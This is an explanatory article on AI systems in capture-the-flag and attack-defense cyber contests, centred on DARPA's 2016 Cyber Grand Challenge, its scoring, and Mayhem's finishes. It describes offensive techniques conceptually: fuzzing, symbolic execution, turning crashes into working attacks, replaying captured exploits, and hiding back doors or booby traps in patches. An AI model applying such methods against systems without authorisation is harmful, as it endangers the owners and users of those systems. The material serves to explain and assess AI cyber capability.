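# AI systems in live attack-defense cyber competitions and human capture-the-flag events

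## Contest formats and the difference between a fixed target and a live opponent

Capture the flag (CTF) is a hacking contest in which teams score by obtaining secret strings, called flags, from deliberately vulnerable software. Hackers have played it since at least 1996, according to CTFd's *Cyber Security Competitions*. Two other kinds of competition test related skills. In one, students defend a company network against professional attackers. In the other, freelance researchers look for flaws in real products for money. AI systems have entered all three since 2016. The first were purpose-built programs that ran without human help. Most recent entrants are agents, which are language models that run commands and use tools in a loop, with little or no human direction.

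In some contests, the entrant works on a fixed target, such as software or a puzzle, that stays the same whatever the entrant does. In others, it faces a live opponent, a person or machine that observes its moves during the contest and responds by attacking, patching or changing tactics. The difference matters because people cite contest results as evidence on whether an AI system could beat people trying to stop it. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a scientific review that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, lists an AI agent's top-5% placing in a major competition alongside the criminal use of AI in cyberattacks. The implications of that placing for a company with active defenders depend on whether the agent faced live defenders in the competition.

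### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a bakery's website lets customers look up their orders, and the page for order 1041 has an address ending in 1041. The server checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the order belongs to them. This omission is a vulnerability, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as a weakness that someone could exploit on purpose or trigger by accident.

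An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a flaw. In this example, a ten-line script could log in once, request orders 1 to 5,000, and save every name and address. A patch is a change that removes the flaw. The right patch checks that the order belongs to the visitor before the page loads. A cruder patch switches off order lookup altogether, which also stops the script but prevents customers from looking up their own orders.

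The organisers turn the bakery into a CTF exercise by storing a flag, an arbitrary string of text, in the delivery note of order 1. Anyone who submits the flag has shown that their exploit works, and a computer can check the submission by comparing it with the stored string. Shellphish's *The 2026 iCTF Competition*, a briefing for a student contest, gives the sample flag `ictf{all_work_and_no_play_makes_AI_a_dull_bot}`.

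### Jeopardy contests

In a jeopardy contest, every team works on the same unchanging puzzles, and teams don't attack each other. The organisers publish a board of tasks in categories such as web security, cryptography and forensics. A team picks a task, downloads a file or connects to a server, finds the flag and submits it. Harder tasks usually earn more points, as CTFtime's *CTF WTF* explains, and the highest total wins. Some organisers also reward speed. A typical event lasts a weekend.

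A jeopardy-style challenge stays the same no matter how many times teams fail to solve it. This makes the format easy to run and score, and most contests use it. CTFd attributes the relative rarity of attack-defense contests to their complexity. Even iCTF, which Shellphish describes as historically an attack-defense competition, has used jeopardy-style challenges since its relaunch in 2023.

### Attack-defense contests

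In an attack-defense contest, each team runs the same vulnerable services, attacks its rivals' copies and patches its own. The best-known example is the final at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a player's account, explains that each team receives a machine with several services on it and plays in rounds called ticks. Every round, the organisers' system checks the services, credits the flags that teams have stolen and submitted, and places fresh flags. An attacker therefore has to keep breaking in each round while the victims try to patch the flaws.

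Organisers also have to score availability, the share of a service's required functions that still work, because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. Price, Zhivich and colleagues make this point in *House Rules* (2018). They designed the scoring for the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest between fully automatic systems, and their formula multiplied availability by the terms for defense and attack. CBS CTF, a small contest, multiplies a service's points by its uptime, so 50% uptime halves them. Under the DEF CON rules that LegitBS's *Building DEF CON CTF* (2017) describes, a team that failed an availability check lost flags to its rivals, much as if they had stolen them. The next organisers, Order of the Overflow, gave no points for uptime in their 2018 rules, *A New Order for a New Era*, because they tested each patch themselves and refused to install one that broke the service.

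A made-up round illustrates the trade-offs between the three kinds of points. Three teams, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each run a copy of the bakery site. The organisers run ten checks on each copy, such as logging in, placing an order and looking up an order, and a team earns 4 availability points for each check its copy passes. A team also earns 10 attack points for each flag it steals from a rival, and 10 defense points if no one steals its own flag.

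Only Ash has a working exploit, and Ash has already added the ownership check to its own copy. Birch suspects a flaw in order lookup but cannot find it, so it switches lookup off. Six of the ten checks then fail because they need lookup. Cedar does nothing.

| Team | Attack | Defense | Availability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash: exploit and careful patch | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Birch: patch that breaks lookup | 0 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
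| Cedar: no action | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Birch stopped the attack and came last. The patch gained Birch 10 defense points but lost it 24 availability points, so Birch would have scored higher by leaving the site unpatched. The patch also denied Ash 10 points, but Ash's lead was still larger than it would have been without the patch. Had Birch left the site alone, Ash would have finished on 70 and Birch on 40, a gap of 30; with the broken patch the gap was 34. Under these rules, a patch that fails one or two checks is worth installing. One that fails three or four lowers Birch's own score but still narrows the gap. At five failed checks the gap is the same with or without the patch, and beyond that the patch both lowers Birch's score and widens the gap.

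Cedar recorded Ash's exploit when it arrived over the network. In the next round, Cedar replays the recording against Birch, which has meanwhile restored the original site. If the organisers publish everyone's patches, Cedar also copies Ash's ownership check. Although Cedar never found the flaw itself, it now draws level with Ash for the round. Both score 60, and Birch scores 40.

In live contests, lost availability points can cancel out the points a team earns from flags. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 15-minute matches between teams of AI agents on a commercial platform that awards up to 300 points for flags and up to 200 for availability. In one match, a team captured a flag worth 100 points but lost 100 availability points. It drew 200 to 200 with an opponent that had captured no flags but kept all its availability points.

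The balance between attack and defense can decide a tournament. The 2018 DEF CON rules weighted attack and defense at 40% each and gave the other 20% to King of the Hill, a side event in which teams compete for the best solution to a shared task. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* reports that the team PPP took the maximum score in both defense and King of the Hill. It still finished second, with 914 points to DEFKOR00T's 940, because DEFKOR00T had stolen more flags.

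Copying like Cedar's is routine. SRLabs describes a 2025 DEF CON service, a simulated jukebox, whose first stage required knowledge of audio modulation. The player's team knew little about this, so it captured a rival's working exploit from the network traffic and replayed it, as many other teams did. Teams disguise their traffic to make this harder. All patches in that final are also public, and some teams hide a back door in their own patch so they can break into the systems of any team that installs it. The 2018 organisers tried to discourage copying by withholding traffic recordings until several teams had exploited a service heavily or play on it had settled.

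### Collegiate network defense

Teams in attack-defense contests both attack and defend, while collegiate network defense assigns those jobs to different people. CIAS, a security centre at the University of Texas at San Antonio, started the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in 2005 to assess how well students could protect a corporate network. A blue team of up to eight students defends the network while the organisers' red team, made up of professional penetration testers, tries to break in. Volunteers play the customers and employees who need the systems to work. Officials also give the students injects, which are business tasks with deadlines, such as a repair ticket or a request from a manager. NCCDC's *Rules and Requirements* (2025), the national rulebook for 2026, forbids blue teams to attack anything outside their own network, under penalty of immediate disqualification.

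Here too, a defender who locks everything down loses points. NECCDL's *2026 Season Regional Blue Team Packet* (2026), the guide for the north-eastern regional, awards half of the available points for working services and half for injects. Successful red team activity can then take away up to half of the possible total, so a team with perfect services and injects could still end up with 50%. If a simulated employee cannot log in, the team loses 5 points from a support budget of 1,000. A team that asks the organisers to restore a server to its starting state loses 30 points the first time. The deduction grows with each penalised request for help, and a restoration that is the fourth such request loses the team 90 points. A good incident report can win back points lost to the red team.

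The red team is a live opponent, but the blue teams never attack each other and only compare scores at the end. The AI company Anthropic also distinguishes live attackers from static challenges in its account of seven competitions it entered with its model Claude in 2025. In the two collegiate defense events, where Claude placed 10th of 28 and 6th of 9, the organisers attacked live and dynamically. The other five competitions had a static set of challenges.

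### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a payment by an organisation to outsiders who report flaws in its real systems. Bounty programmes have no rounds or planted flags. A researcher chooses a company whose programme permits testing, finds a flaw and reports it through a platform such as HackerOne. The company then decides what the report is worth. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, for example, describes how the software firm's staff review the platform's own validation, investigate further where needed, close duplicates and out-of-scope reports, calculate a severity score, and pass valid reports to the people responsible for the repair.

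HackerOne ranks researchers by reputation points. According to its *Reputation* page, a researcher gains 7 points for an accepted report, loses 5 for an invalid one and loses 10 for spam. A bounty adds between 10 and 50 points, depending on how it compares with that programme's usual payments. An accepted report with a somewhat above-average bounty earns 32 points, while two accepted reports with small bounties earn 34, so a researcher can outrank someone who found a more severe flaw by submitting more reports. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* also lists separate rankings by country, type of flaw and type of system, each for a selected period, so "first on the leaderboard" can refer to quite different achievements.

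Bug bounty programs involve real flaws, unlike CTFs, and the systems may have filters and monitoring in front of them. But the owner has invited the researcher in. The target changes as the company repairs the flaws that researchers report, though normally only after the researcher has earned the credit. Other researchers matter mainly because they may report a flaw first. HackerOne's *Report States* classes a report of a flaw that the company already knows about as a duplicate, worth at most 2 points.

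### Four questions to put to a contest

The names of the formats are a rough guide at best, because organisers mix them and change the rules from year to year. Four questions get at the difference more directly:

1. Does the target change in response to the entrant?
2. Does anyone attack the entrant's own systems?
3. Can rivals see and copy its exploits or patches?
4. Or do rivals only race it to the same puzzles?

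| Format | Target responds? | Entrant under attack? | Rivals can copy? | Only a race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeopardy | No | No | No | Yes |
| Attack-defense | Yes, rivals patch | Yes, by rivals | Often, from traffic or public patches | No |
| Collegiate defense | Yes, the red team changes tactics | Yes, by the red team | Only tools that teams must publish beforehand | Between blue teams, yes |
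| Bug bounty | After a report, when the owner repairs the flaw | No | Not before the report is public | Largely |

Whether rivals can affect a team's play matters most for reading a headline about its result. Suppose an agent finishes 12th of 400 teams in a jeopardy contest. Without the other 399, it would have solved the same puzzles at the same times, because those teams never did anything to it. Its rank depends on how many of them were slower or solved less, so the same performance would rank higher in a weaker field. An attack-defense contest can't be held without rivals, because the agent would have nobody to steal flags from, nobody patching against its attacks, and nobody trying to break into its systems.

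In a race, an agent can also try a thousand inputs, make a lot of noise and run twenty copies of itself on twenty puzzles without penalty. On a defended network, some of that activity would set off an alarm, and a defender could respond. The same limitation applied when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, but Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the network had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for triggering alerts. The researchers concluded that they could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

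*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how much a live opponent affects an attacker's results. The researchers ran an attacking agent on practice networks, first alone and then against a defending agent that hardened machines and responded to intrusions during the attack. On two of the networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the share of flags the attacker captured fell from 100% to 0% under the most effective defensive arrangement. The defender did less well on a simulated enterprise network, where the attacker became three times slower but still took over slightly more than half as many machines as before. The networks were the same in both conditions, so the defender is the most likely cause of the drop. The defenders were software, however, so the results provide little evidence of how a human security team would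 perform. Several of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, a company that builds security agents.

The value of jeopardy contests is open to argument. *Cybersecurity AI: The World's Top AI Agent for Security Capture-the-Flag (CTF)* (2025), a paper promoting a competing agent, calls them a solved game for well-engineered agents and argues that attack-defense contests should replace them. That probably undervalues jeopardy contests. DEF CON picks its finalists through a jeopardy qualifier, which makes sense only if solving puzzles and beating live opponents draw on some of the same skills. A team that cannot find a flaw cannot use it against opponents, unless it copies another team's attack. But the qualifier does not test how well a team handles opponents who attack back, which it first faces in the final.

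## The Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016: seven machines attack and patch

The Cyber Grand Challenge was the first attack-defense contest in which every player was a machine. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016 to see whether software could find, prove and repair flaws in programs that nobody had analysed before. Seven cyber reasoning systems, which do all three jobs without human help, competed for about nine hours. The builders of the top three won $2 million, $1 million and $750,000.

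### From 104 teams to seven

The contest opened in 2014 with 104 teams, according to *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, a set of slides by Davidson, a member of the team that came second. Early trials cut the field to 28, and a qualifying event in June 2015 cut it to seven.

The qualifier tested the machines on fixed targets. According to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the archive of the contest's data, each machine had 24 hours to work on 131 programs with undisclosed flaws. For each program, it could return a repaired version and an input that crashed the original. The organisers then tested the repairs against attacks that the programs' authors had prepared and attacks that the other teams had submitted. Price and colleagues explain that a repair had to block at least one of the prepared attacks to earn any points, so a machine that only attacked scored nothing. A perfect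 repair earned 2 points without a working attack and could earn 4 with one.

Teams could block attacks without fixing the flaw, because nobody could adjust an attack after seeing the repair. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that wherever at least one qualifying team's machine found a crash, it rewrote the crashing instruction so that the program quit instead. A program that quits has not technically crashed, so the team collected defense points. Shellphish, the Santa Barbara group that also runs iCTF, built a machine that inserted thousands of bytes of empty space into the memory a program uses, so that an overlong input prepared for the original would not reach anything important. An attacker who could see the new version would only have had to send a longer input.

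Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the security firm's machine found flaws in 65 of the 131 programs and rewrote 94 of them, but a fault in the system left it ninth, two places short of the final. The firm took its result as proof that a machine could do the work of a talented software auditor, though one day with deliberately flawed programs is limited evidence for that claim.

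### The rules of the final

In the final, the machines competed against each other without help from their builders. DARPA's *Finalist Event Information* scheduled all outside access to end at 3 p.m. on 3 August, after which the organisers disconnected the cables and sealed the network. A machine might then play several practice matches before the real one, with no signal indicating which match was real. The final ran for 96 rounds over 9 hours and 12 minutes, according to Lunge Technology, or just under six minutes per round.

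The machines attacked and defended 82 services during the day, usually about 15 at a time. DARPA called these challenge sets because some consisted of several programs working together. Each was new and contained at least one flaw for which its author had supplied a working attack. The machines received the services as binaries, the compiled form that a processor runs, without the source code or the supplied attacks.

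The services ran on DECREE, a stripped-down operating system that DARPA built on top of Linux for the contest. A program can make hundreds of different requests to ordinary Linux, but it could make only seven to DECREE: to stop, send data, receive data, wait for data, claim memory, release memory or get random numbers. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) explains that a DECREE program could not save files and that each new connection started a fresh copy of it. These limits spared the builders of the competing machines most of the work of modelling a real computer. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE was the main reason the contest was possible with the technology of the time.

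An attacker submitted a proof of vulnerability, an input that demonstrably triggers a flaw, instead of stealing a string of text. In the final, the proof was a small program that the organisers ran against a rival's service. One way to succeed was to crash the service with particular values in two of the processor's registers, one of which was the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction. The proof and the organisers' system agreed on the values beforehand, so an accidental crash did not count. An attacker who controls the instruction pointer can often make a program run code of the attacker's choosing, which is why the test required this control. The other way to succeed was to extract four consecutive bytes from a page of secret random data, which stood in for a password or an encryption key.

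A machine could defend a service by submitting a replacement binary, which was a rewritten version of the program, or rules for a network filter that inspected incoming traffic. Both took time to take effect. If a machine submitted a replacement in round 10, its service was down for all of round 11 and the new version went live in round 12. A proof submitted in round 10 ran in round 11. Rivals could download the replacement while the service was down and look for flaws in it.

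Each machine had far more information about its rivals than human teams usually have. It could download all their replacement binaries and filter rules, along with most of the network traffic, including the attacks. It also received the results of its own attacks, crash signals from its services, measurements of how much its patches had slowed those services, and every machine's score.

### How the machines found, proved and repaired flaws

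Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly on slightly altered inputs until one makes it crash. According to Team Shellphish, all seven finalists used the same free fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop. It records which jumps between blocks of code each input causes. If an input causes a jump that no earlier input had caused, the fuzzer keeps that input and alters it further. This lets it reach deeper parts of the program without analyzing what the program does.

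Fuzzers struggle with checks that require an exact value. Suppose a service for placing orders accepts a four-byte discount code and, if the code is right, copies the customer's note into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. A longer note overwrites adjacent memory. A fuzzer could find this overflow in seconds if it got past the discount code, but a random four-byte guess is right only about once in 4.3 billion attempts.

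Symbolic execution uses algebra to get past such checks. It treats the input as a set of unknowns, follows the program's instructions, and records the condition that the unknowns must meet at each branch. A program called a constraint solver then finds an input that meets those conditions. TechSpot's *Mayhem is a machine that can automatically detect, exploit, and patch* quotes a toy example from David Brumley, head of the company that built Mayhem, in which the program's logic becomes an equation such as "x + 5 = 7" for the solver to solve. For the order service, the solver would derive the right discount code from the comparison. The method's weakness is that the number of routes through a program multiplies with every branch, so forty yes-or-no branches in a row allow about a trillion routes.

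Mechanical Phish, Shellphish's machine, combined the two methods in a tool called Driller. The fuzzer ran first. When it found an input that reached new code, Driller traced that input's path symbolically and looked for branches the fuzzer had never taken. If the solver could produce an input that took one of them, Driller passed it to the fuzzer. In the example, the solver would supply the discount code, and the fuzzer would then lengthen the note until the service crashed.

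A crash earned nothing in the final until the machine had turned it into a proof. Mechanical Phish had three ways of doing this:

- A fast tool changed the crashing input one byte at a time to see which bytes ended up in which registers.
- A slower one traced the crash symbolically and solved for an input that put the required values in place.
- A tracer looked for leaks that caused no crash at all, by following the secret page's contents through the program to its output.

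Some services also required the answer to a puzzle, such as the product of two random numbers, before accepting further input. Mechanical Phish therefore included a constraint solver in every proof so that the proof could compute the answer during the attack.

Shellphish had planned for its machine, Mechanical Phish, to repair individual flaws, but the team ran short of people, so the machine applied the same protections to nearly every program. One of them scrambled return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue when a function finishes. If an attacker overwrote such an address, the program would unscramble a value it had never scrambled and jump to a useless location. Another blocked any output that contained four consecutive bytes of the secret page. These protections hid flaws without removing them, and they slowed the programs down. To compensate, Mechanical Phish took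 each binary apart, removed wasted instructions and put it back together, often with no net loss of speed.

The organisers hoped for targeted repairs and penalised slow programs to discourage blanket protections. This did not quite work, because they had also padded the small test programs with an embedded PDF file and a pointless calculation over its contents. Price and colleagues report that teams discovered the padding in practice sessions, removed it, and used the time and memory they saved to offset the overhead of blanket protections.

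Mayhem, the eventual winner, relied more heavily on symbolic execution, though it also used fuzzing. It grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, where an earlier version had found 1,200 crashes in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, by spending 15 minutes on each program. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* says the company spent two years and thousands of hours preparing Mayhem for the contest, much of it on the symbolic executor. The clearest difference from Mechanical Phish was how rarely Mayhem patched. It replaced only 10 binaries in the final, while Mechanical Phish made 107 submissions. Brumley (2018) describes a choice between installing a patch and holding it back if it slowed the program or broke a function.

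### The scoring formula, with one round worked out

For each service in each round, a machine earned

**100 × availability × security × evaluation**

DARPA scored availability from 0 to 1, using the lower of two measurements, one of how many of the organisers' tests the service passed and one of how well it performed. A patch could add up to 5% to running time or memory use, and up to 20% to file size, without lowering the performance measurement. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the machine's copy of the service during the round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by one sixth for each of the six rivals that the machine's own proof worked against, up to 2.

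Here is a made-up round with four services. One machine has been busy, and another has never touched its services.

| Service | The busy machine's position | Busy machine | Idle machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Good patch in place, and its proof beats three of six rivals, including the idle machine | 1 × 2 × 1.5 → 300 | 1 × 1 × 1 → 100 |
| Mail | Unpatched, and a rival's proof beats both machines | 1 × 1 × 1 → 100 | 1 × 1 × 1 → 100 |
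| Chess | Down while a replacement waits to go live; nobody has an attack | 0 | 1 × 2 × 1 → 200 |
| Ledger | Slow patch in place; nobody has an attack | 0.8 × 2 × 1 → 160 | 1 × 2 × 1 → 200 |
| Total | | 560 | 600 |

The busy machine has a working attack and a good patch, but it still loses the round by 40 points. Its patch for Chess causes downtime, which immediately loses it 200 points. The patch then gains it 100 extra points in each later round in which it blocks an attack, so it must block attacks in at least three rounds to come out ahead. If no rival ever finds the flaw, the machine never recovers the 200 points. If the service had already been under attack, the downtime would have lost the machine only 100 points, and it would have come out ahead in the second round in which the patch blocked an attack.

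A machine could run a proof up to ten times per round against each rival's copy of a service, with no penalty for failures. A proof that succeeded against all six rivals doubled the attacker's score for that service and halved each victim's. The main risk of attacking was that a victim might copy the attack from its traffic.

### How Mayhem won

DARPA announced the winner and the runner-up the next morning but took until 7 August to verify third place (DARPA, 2016). In the table below, the point totals and counts come from Team Shellphish and the rankings from the University of Virginia's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. A flag is one successful proof against one rival in one round, and a lost service-round is a round in which at least one rival broke into a given service.

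| System (team) | Points | Flags captured (offense rank) | Service-rounds lost (defense rank) | Availability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem (ForAllSecure) | 270,042 | 187 (6th) | 160 (6th) | 1st |
| Xandra (TECHx) | 262,036 | 214 (4th) | 61 (1st) | 2nd |
| Mechanical Phish (Shellphish) | 254,452 | 402 (1st) | 68 (2nd) | 5th |
| Rubeus (Deep Red) | 251,759 | 265 (3rd) | 87 (3rd) | 4th |
| Galactica (CodeJitsu) | 247,534 | 392 (2nd) | 104 (4th) | 6th |
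| Jima (CSDS) | 246,437 | 22 (7th) | 189 (7th) | 3rd |
| Crspy (Disekt) | 236,248 | 210 (5th) | 127 (5th) | 7th |

Mayhem won the contest despite ranking sixth of seven in both attack and defense. It ranked so low partly because it broke down. It captured its last flag in round 49 and did nothing for about the last 30 rounds. Up to round 49 it had captured 185 flags, second only to Mechanical Phish's 206, so its low attack rank mostly reflects the hours it was out of action.

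The breakdown reduced Mayhem's lead surprisingly little. In the round-by-round scores that DARPA released, Mayhem led Xandra by 9,544 points after round 49 and by 8,006 at the end. Xandra gained only about 1,500 points in 46 rounds, even though Mayhem was barely playing. The organisers' infrastructure kept Mayhem's services running, and an untouched service that nobody had broken into earned 200 points a round. Mayhem collected 125,028 points in those 46 rounds, slightly fewer than the roughly 125,300 that a machine would have collected if it had never touched its services.

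### What a team that did nothing would have scored

Team Shellphish used the contest data to calculate how an idle machine would have scored over the whole day. They assumed that once any machine had proved a flaw in a service, the same attack would have worked on the idle machine in every later round. Their imaginary "Team NOP", named after the processor instruction that does nothing, scored 255,678 points. It would have come third, 1,226 points ahead of Mechanical Phish, and won $750,000. A simpler count from the same data treats the idle machine as broken into only in rounds when some proof succeeded. That count gives 258,500 points, also enough for third.

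The estimate could be too generous, because machines might have had working attacks that never scored since every rival had patched, but that would have hurt an idle team. Team Shellphish doubts there were many, since Mayhem patched so little. Replaying a contest with one player changed is easier to justify with machines that mostly followed fixed policies than with people, who would notice the idle team and attack it.

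Shellphish ran the same calculation for a Mechanical Phish that attacked as it really did but never patched. It would have scored 267,065 and come second. Set beside the other two totals, this separates the value of attacking from the cost of patching. Attacking earned Mechanical Phish about 11,400 points more than idleness would have, and patching then cost it about 12,600. Davidson, whose team built Xandra, arrived at nearly the same cost for Mechanical Phish's defense, 12,146 points. Davidson's figures for all seven machines split the effect of defending into services that rivals attacked successfully and services that they never did:

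| System | Services never successfully attacked | Services successfully attacked | Net effect of defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | −477 | +8,849 | +8,372 |
| Xandra | −13,441 | +15,071 | +1,630 |
| Mechanical Phish | −25,308 | +13,162 | −12,146 |
| Rubeus | −10,901 | +473 | −10,429 |
| Galactica | −25,385 | +8,188 | −17,197 |
| Jima | −10,903 | +244 | −10,659 |
| Crspy | −27,971 | +3,280 | −24,690 |

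All seven machines gained points by defending services that came under attack, but five of them lost more points by defending services that weren't attacked. Mayhem, the winner, lost almost no points to unnecessary patches, and its net gain from defending was slightly larger than its winning margin.

The others patched too much because they expected more attacks. Shellphish had assumed that machines would exploit about 70% of the services, roughly the share that teams had crashed in the qualifier. At that rate, patching everything makes sense. But the machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 services, or 24%. Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone. If Mechanical Phish had patched a service only after attacking it, on the theory that victims would soon copy the attack, it would have scored 271,506 and beaten Mayhem by about 1,500 points.

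Doing nothing scored well mostly because the attackers were weak, so these numbers are not a general argument against patching. A service stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average, so one patch took it offline for about 6% of its life, far more downtime than most real updates cause. The organisers made this penalty large on purpose, to stop teams from swapping binaries constantly. They also dropped the challenge authors' prepared attacks, which had punished unrepaired flaws in the qualifier. A patch could therefore earn points only if a rival was able to exploit the flaw, and usually none was. Price and colleagues concede that keeping the prepared attacks might have given the machines more reason to defend and shown their patching skills better.

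### How far the machines responded to each other

Under the rules, every machine faced live opponents and could see in detail what they were doing. But the machines mostly kept to policies their builders had chosen beforehand.

Price and colleagues describe three teams' patching habits without naming the teams. One machine usually replaced a binary only after a sign that someone had broken into the service. It then kept the replacement even when feedback showed that availability had dropped to zero, because its builders had at the last minute removed the code for handling that case. A second machine replaced all but three of its services, apparently regardless of whether anyone had attacked them, and restored the original if availability suffered. The third did much the same with about half of its services.

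Shellphish's team knew before the final that patching in response to an attack was the better policy. They rejected it because they could not reliably tell when an attack had succeeded. Services also crashed for other reasons, and replaying suspicious traffic often gave no clear answer. Xandra may have come closest to this policy. Attackers compromised more of its services than Mechanical Phish's, 14 against 12, but it lost them for fewer rounds in total. Team Shellphish infer that Xandra could probably detect attacks and patched when it did. Its patches may also have been better. Davidson reports that a rival got past Xandra's defenses only once, on one service for one round.

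The machines adjusted even less when attacking. Mechanical Phish attacked everything as early and as often as it could. Its builders had considered holding attacks back so that victims couldn't copy them, but they had no reliable way to tell whether a victim already had the attack. A scheduling bug then stopped the machine from analysing traffic after the first 15 rounds. Another machine submitted random guesses of the secret page's contents whenever it lacked a real attack. One guess was right, but at least twice the machine replaced a working attack with a wrong guess.

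Machines were given open access to rivals' patches so that they could hunt for new flaws in them, but Price and colleagues found no evidence that any machine exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had introduced by accident. One reason is that teams booby-trapped their patches. Mechanical Phish's patches contained code that made a common analysis tool hang forever, which also broke part of the live display for the audience. Shellphish did not dare to run its own heavier analysis on rivals' patches and knew of no team that did. Another team added an obvious decoy flaw to most of its patches. The flaw looked exploitable in an analyst's test environment, but attackers could not reach it on the contest's hardware, and several opposing machines wasted effort building attacks on it. Multiple teams also hid back doors in their patches, but no rival installed a patch containing one.

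The decoy came closest to one player outwitting another in the final, but a person had thought of it in advance. The machines did respond to events, such as by deploying a prepared patch after a suspicious crash or withdrawing one that ran slowly. But neither Price and colleagues nor Team Shellphish describes a machine that changed its approach during the day because of how a particular rival was playing. A machine that doesn't adapt to its rivals is much easier to face than a person who notices that an attack has stopped working and tries to find out why.

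### Small programs and a single run

Davidson says the machines found and patched versions of famous flaws, including Heartbleed, in under five minutes. Heartbleed had gone unnoticed in real systems for more than two years. But the contest's versions were in programs so small that using one extra page of memory could reduce a service's availability score to zero. Real servers have file systems, databases, user accounts and millions of lines of code to search.

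Each of the 82 services was small and contained a flaw that its author could demonstrate, but for 62 of them, no machine produced a working attack in the final. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 binaries but turned only 15 into attacks. Its builders blame some of the shortfall on a stray line of code that switched off part of the attack system for services made of several programs, and the rest on scheduling faults they never identified.

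With only one final, faults like these and measurement error had a large effect on the order of finish. All seven copies of a service should have had the same availability in its first round, before anyone could have patched it, but the averages ranged from 0.9985 for Jima to 0.9824 for Mechanical Phish. Team Shellphish calculate that swapping the luckiest and unluckiest machines could have closed a 3.2% gap in total score, which is larger than the gap between second and third place. Services also interfered with each other. After Mechanical Phish patched one service in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched services collapsed. Its score fell from 2,792 points in that round to 1,048 in the next, and it withdrew every patch it had in place. Team Shellphish do not think such errors could have cost Mayhem first place, but the order below it might well have been different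 on another day.

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, still had entrants find and repair flaws, but not attack each other. The organisers of the DEF CON final invited Mayhem to play against the human teams on the same weekend as the Cyber Grand Challenge, so it faced opponents who could change their approach.

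## The DEF CON final: Mayhem in 2016 and language models since 2025

Mayhem entered the DEF CON final as its own team in August 2016 and played against human teams the day after it won the Cyber Grand Challenge. In the August 2025 final, players on human teams used language models to work on individual challenges.

### How the organisers changed the game for Mayhem

LegitBS, which ran the final from 2013 to 2017, gave the human teams a year's warning by announcing at the close of the 2015 conference that the winning machine would play in the next final. It had already put two puzzles for DECREE, DARPA's stripped-down operating system, into that year's qualifier. The announcements that accompany LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) list the Cyber Grand Challenge as a qualifying event alongside human contests such as PlaidCTF.

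For the 2016 final, LegitBS moved the human teams onto the platform Mayhem already used, so Mayhem did not have to be adapted to the usual DEF CON game. In earlier finals, each team had a privileged account on a server, where it could swap programs and kill suspicious processes, and the services came in many formats. In 2016, every service was a DECREE binary, and teams uploaded their patches, filter rules and proofs of vulnerability to the scoring system, which ran everything. As in the machine final, teams could download each other's patches, and installing a patch took a service down for a round. Tyler Nighswander, captain of the Carnegie Mellon team PPP, says in ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that the two sets of organisers had agreed to use the same platform.

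Because teams could upload only binaries and filter rules, human players had much less room for what LegitBS calls "superman defenses". Teams with their own servers had sometimes used these defenses, such as virtualization that protects flags in memory or a block on the system calls an attacker needs to read flags from disk. The human teams also had some automation. Before the contest, LegitBS published a simulator of the scoring interface and urged teams to build their own tools around it.

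In a hypothetical example in the rules, one team begins attacking another in round 17. The victim notices the traffic, confirms the flaw, writes a patch and uploads it in round 20. The service is down in round 21 and works again in round 22. A machine could not avoid the round of downtime, but it might need fewer than three rounds to write the patch. For this reason, Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge for DARPA, planned to watch the first few minutes. He still did not expect Mayhem to do well, and said that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking".

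Some players had doubts about inviting a machine. In the 2015 post *ctf is dead long live ctf*, fuzyll expected a turning point but was not convinced it would be a good one for the DEF CON contest. fuzyll's employer had an entry in the Cyber Grand Challenge, so the doubts did not come from hostility to the technology. fuzyll also noted that Walker had been comparing the project to the World Computer Chess Championship since DARPA announced the project in 2013. The hope was that an automated system would one day beat people at hacking, as IBM's Deep Blue had at chess.

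### Where Mayhem finished, and why

Mayhem came last of 15, as Walker had predicted.

| Place | Team | Final score | Share of winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 | 100% |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 | 87% |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 | 86% |
| 4 | HITCON | 93,539 | 82% |
| 5 | KaisHack GoN | 91,331 | 80% |
| 6 | LC↯BC | 84,412 | 74% |
| 7 | Eat Sleep Pwn Repeat | 80,859 | 71% |
| 8 | binja | 80,812 | 71% |
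| 9 | pasten | 78,518 | 69% |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 | 69% |
| 11 | 9447 | 77,722 | 68% |
| 12 | Dragon Sector | 75,320 | 66% |
| 13 | !SpamAndHex | 73,993 | 65% |
| 14 | 侍 (Samurai) | 73,368 | 65% |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 | 63% |

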